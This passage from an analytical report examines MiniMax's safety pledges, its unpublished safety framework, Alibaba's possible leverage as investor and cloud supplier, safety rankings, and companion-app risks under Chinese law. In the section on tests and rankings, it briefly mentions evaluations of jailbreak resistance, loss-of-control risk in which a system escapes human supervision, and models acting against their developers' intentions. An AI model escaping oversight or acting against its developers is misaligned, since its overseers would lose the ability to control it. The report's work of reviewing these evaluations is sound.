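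MiniMax had no hedge fund behind it, but it had other investors. HongShan had committed to the same round, and MiniMax raised another $514 million in the next two rounds without new money from Alibaba. Without Alibaba, it could probably still have raised enough to continue in 2024, though perhaps later, at a lower valuation or with a smaller training budget.

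## MiniMax's safety commitments and the investors' part in them

### Whether the round carried a safety condition

Neither MiniMax nor Alibaba has disclosed a safety condition on the 2024 investment. None of the investor rights that MiniMax listed covers how it tests or releases its models. An undisclosed condition could have existed, but it would probably have ended with the other special rights when MiniMax went public.

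The investors also signed too early to have required either of the safety pledges that MiniMax has since joined. They had all signed by mid-March 2024, two months before the first pledge existed and about nine months before the second. If Alibaba played any part in MiniMax's decision to join the pledges, it did so later, as a shareholder.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

The first pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. It covers frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the 16 original signatories. MiniMax joined on 7 February 2025 along with 01.AI, the chip designer Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The UK government's official page, *Frontier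 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that new signatories were added on that date.

The central promise concerns risk thresholds, the points at which a model would be too dangerous to release without further safeguards, for example because it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Signatories promise to set thresholds, explain how they chose them and assess whether a model has crossed one. If they can't bring the risk back below the threshold, they promise not to develop or release the model. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to publishing a safety framework that explains how they do this.

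China's AI Industry Alliance launched the second pledge in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first 17 signatories, which include Alibaba and Shanghai Xiyu Technology, MiniMax's operating company in China. Alibaba had not joined the Seoul commitments by November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, checked whether eight leading developers had signed.

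| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Joined 7 February 2025 | Among the first signatories |
| Alibaba | Not signed (November 2025) | Among the first signatories |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Have expert "red teams" try to make a model misbehave before each release or update |
| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
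| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or release the model | No promise to withhold it |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Safety measures and each model's abilities and limits, with no deadline |

The Chinese text goes further in some areas, asking companies to put a named leader in charge of AI safety, guard against tampering with training data, test their infrastructure for weaknesses and take suitable precautions when they release open-source models. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the two texts similar enough to suggest that the Seoul commitments had inspired the Chinese ones. It suggested that the Chinese version may have left out red lines because the government was trying to boost the economy with AI and did not want to appear to overregulate it.

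The Chinese pledge may still matter more to the companies that signed it. The think tank that announced it belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the alliance. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs may therefore get early notice of what Chinese law will later require, which the Seoul commitments don't offer.

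The Seoul commitments apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so MiniMax could argue that its models fall short of that level and are not covered. This would be awkward, because MiniMax told investors in 2026 that M2.5 had set an industry record in programming, and it presumably believed it had frontier models when it signed the pledge.

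### What MiniMax has published

MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments on a Friday, and the deadline for publishing a safety framework was the Paris summit, which opened the following Monday. Missing that deadline would mean little by itself, but MiniMax still had no published framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Zhipu and 01.AI had not published one either, so none of the three Chinese signatories had kept this part of the promise. Nvidia and Magic had both published one. Magic is also a start-up, so a lack of staff or money is a poor excuse for MiniMax.

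Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by then, according to the December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. They found that the scores were low and many of the commitments were vague. A framework from MiniMax would have given outsiders commitments to hold the company to, though it would not have guaranteed good practice.

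The most detailed public account of MiniMax's own precautions is the sustainability section of its *Annual Report 2025*, which the board approved in April 2026. MiniMax reviews each product for security, ethics and legal compliance from the start of the project until it withdraws the product. It screens content automatically and then by hand, handles users' complaints and penalises people who break its rules. It also has a procedure for company-wide risks, in which business teams report problems, the legal team coordinates the response and internal auditors check the system.

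These measures mainly address unlawful or offensive content, data leaks and ordinary business risks. MiniMax's account of its product safety work includes no risk thresholds and no tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. The company identified 24 issues that matter to its long-term business, from waste management to responsible marketing. Severe risks from its models are not a separate issue on the list, although "product responsibility" could be broad enough to include them.

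Several of the measures would also fail once a model leaves MiniMax's servers. The company released Text-01 and M1 as open-source models, which others can download, modify and run on their own computers. MiniMax can't screen those users' conversations, close their accounts or recall the copies. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models than for a chatbot that the developer can correct or switch off.

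MiniMax has a whistleblowing policy that lets employees report suspected wrongdoing anonymously, recognises their right to go to regulators, and bans retaliation. It covers financial, compliance and "other matters", so a concern about an unsafe model might qualify.

### Independent tests and rankings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known ranking of developers' safety practices, does not include MiniMax, but it does include Alibaba Cloud. For the index, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, with a score of 0.87 (an A is worth 4.0), while Anthropic came first with 2.66. Alibaba did best on current harms, with a C-, and failed on both risk assessment and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more powerful systems. The reviewers credited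 it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. They also noted that it had no published safety framework and urged it to adopt and publish a whistleblowing policy.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, scored 0.88, almost the same as Alibaba, though it had signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba had not. MiniMax's signature is therefore weak evidence of how it would have scored. The large American developers score higher, but the index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line. By mid-2026 the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model had weakened somewhat even among the companies that had done most to implement it.

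Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation that publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, includes MiniMax's models in its tests. Its monitoring platform started in 2025 with models from 15 developers. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which a system escapes human supervision. Concordia AI scores each model's abilities and safeguards separately, and rates very able models with weak safeguards as the riskiest.

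In the first results, from late 2025, the risk scores of MiniMax's models for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons rose early on and then fell. The scores of Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models followed the same pattern. Alibaba did not finance DeepSeek, so the similarity between MiniMax and Qwen doesn't show that Alibaba passed on its methods. A change across Chinese developers, such as better training against harmful requests, would explain the pattern in all three.

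Even after the decline, MiniMax's models were not safe by the platform's standards. In a test of 31 methods for tricking models into ignoring their safeguards, only the Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the field while protection against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

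Signing a pledge also seems a poor guide to which developers take precautions. In October 2026 the newsletter reported curbs on the use of Moonshot's model, Kimi, for cyberattacks. Moonshot was not among the first signatories of the Chinese commitments and had not joined the Seoul commitments by the end of 2025.

### Companion apps and Chinese law

For most of MiniMax's users, the more immediate risks come from the companion apps Talkie and Xingye. A user may become dependent on a virtual character, or a child may have a sexual conversation with one. The two apps had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, out of 27.6 million for all of MiniMax's products.

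The apps also give MiniMax a financial reason to keep people talking. They brought in 63.7% of its revenue in 2024, and figures MiniMax published before its listing show that three quarters of this came from advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, the apps' share of revenue fell to 35.1%, and advertising's share of the apps' revenue fell to 60%. An app funded by advertising earns more when people spend longer in it, so reminders to take a break or limits for children directly cost it money. Subscriptions weaken that link, because a subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for five hours.

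In discussing product safety in its annual report, MiniMax says it revised its rules on vulgar content and gave users clearer ways to report abuse. These changes should help children too, but the discussion does not mention minors or describe any age checks or time limits.

Chinese law is stricter than either pledge on some of these points. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, ban a long list of political and other content and require providers to keep minors from becoming overly dependent on their services. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. MiniMax must follow these rules whether or not it signs a pledge. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed further rules for AI companions. Under the draft, providers would have to show a reminder after two hours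 of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before a minor uses an app for emotional companionship, and have a human take over when a user expresses suicidal intentions.

The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They cover Xingye but not Talkie, which MiniMax runs for users abroad. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside the mainland, so foreign law and the company's own policies govern most of its business.

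The Chinese authorities have also started paying more attention to the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Version 3.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework came out the same month. If binding rules follow, they could change MiniMax's testing more than a pledge with no penalty for breaking it.

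### What Alibaba could have demanded

An investor that also sells computing power can press for safeguards by making them a condition of its investment or writing them into the cloud contract. Alibaba's contract could, for example, require MiniMax to test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model trained on Alibaba's machines. Alibaba would know what to ask for, since it has safety staff in both its Qwen team and its security department. It also has a financial reason to ask, because a serious accident or a ban on Talkie in a large market would hurt the value of its shareholding, which is well over a billion dollars.

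Alibaba's leverage over MiniMax as an investor and as a supplier of computing power peaked at different times. Its leverage as an investor was greatest in March 2024, when MiniMax bought little computing power from it. By the time Alibaba became a major supplier, it had already paid for its shares and had few votes. MiniMax also avoids large long-term cloud contracts, so it could respond to an unwelcome condition by moving its work to another supplier.

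Such a condition is harder still because the two companies are rivals. If Alibaba told MiniMax to delay a model that competed with Qwen, MiniMax could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. Alibaba could avoid this suspicion by imposing the same terms on every large customer and on its own Qwen team, but it would risk losing business to other cloud companies. An agreement with those companies would remove much of that risk. Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine all signed the Chinese commitments alongside Alibaba, so the industry alliance would be an obvious place to negotiate it.

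Alibaba probably did not want to press MiniMax at all. It earns money when MiniMax trains and runs more models, and it would have been asking MiniMax for a safety framework that Alibaba itself had not published. Its other investments also suggest that it did not push for safety commitments. Alibaba was a shareholder in all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax), but this is weak evidence of its influence because it had backed most of China's leading AI start-ups, and any group of signatories was likely to include several of them. Baichuan and Moonshot, which Alibaba also backed, had signed neither pledge by the dates of the available lists, even though Alibaba reportedly put twice as much into Moonshot as into MiniMax.

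Singer offers a simpler explanation for the new signatures. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the 2024 summit, and the Paris summit gave those companies a second chance to join. MiniMax's large foreign business also gave it a separate reason to sign an international pledge.

Alibaba's representative on the board, Chen Yingjie, can raise safety there but sits on none of its four committees. The audit committee oversees environmental, social and governance risks, and MiniMax reports on product safety under that heading. The committee's members include Liu Wei of miHoYo, which therefore has a more direct role than Alibaba in checking how MiniMax manages these risks, although it is a smaller investor.

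Alibaba has one formal power it could use without the founders' consent. Shareholders with at least 10% of the votes, counted at one vote per share, can call a general meeting and add resolutions to its agenda. Alibaba holds about 11% of the shares, so it could force a public vote on whether MiniMax should publish its risk thresholds. The resolution would fail if Yan opposed it, but he would have to explain why MiniMax was refusing to do something it had already promised. Alibaba would lose this power if new share issues took its stake below 10%.
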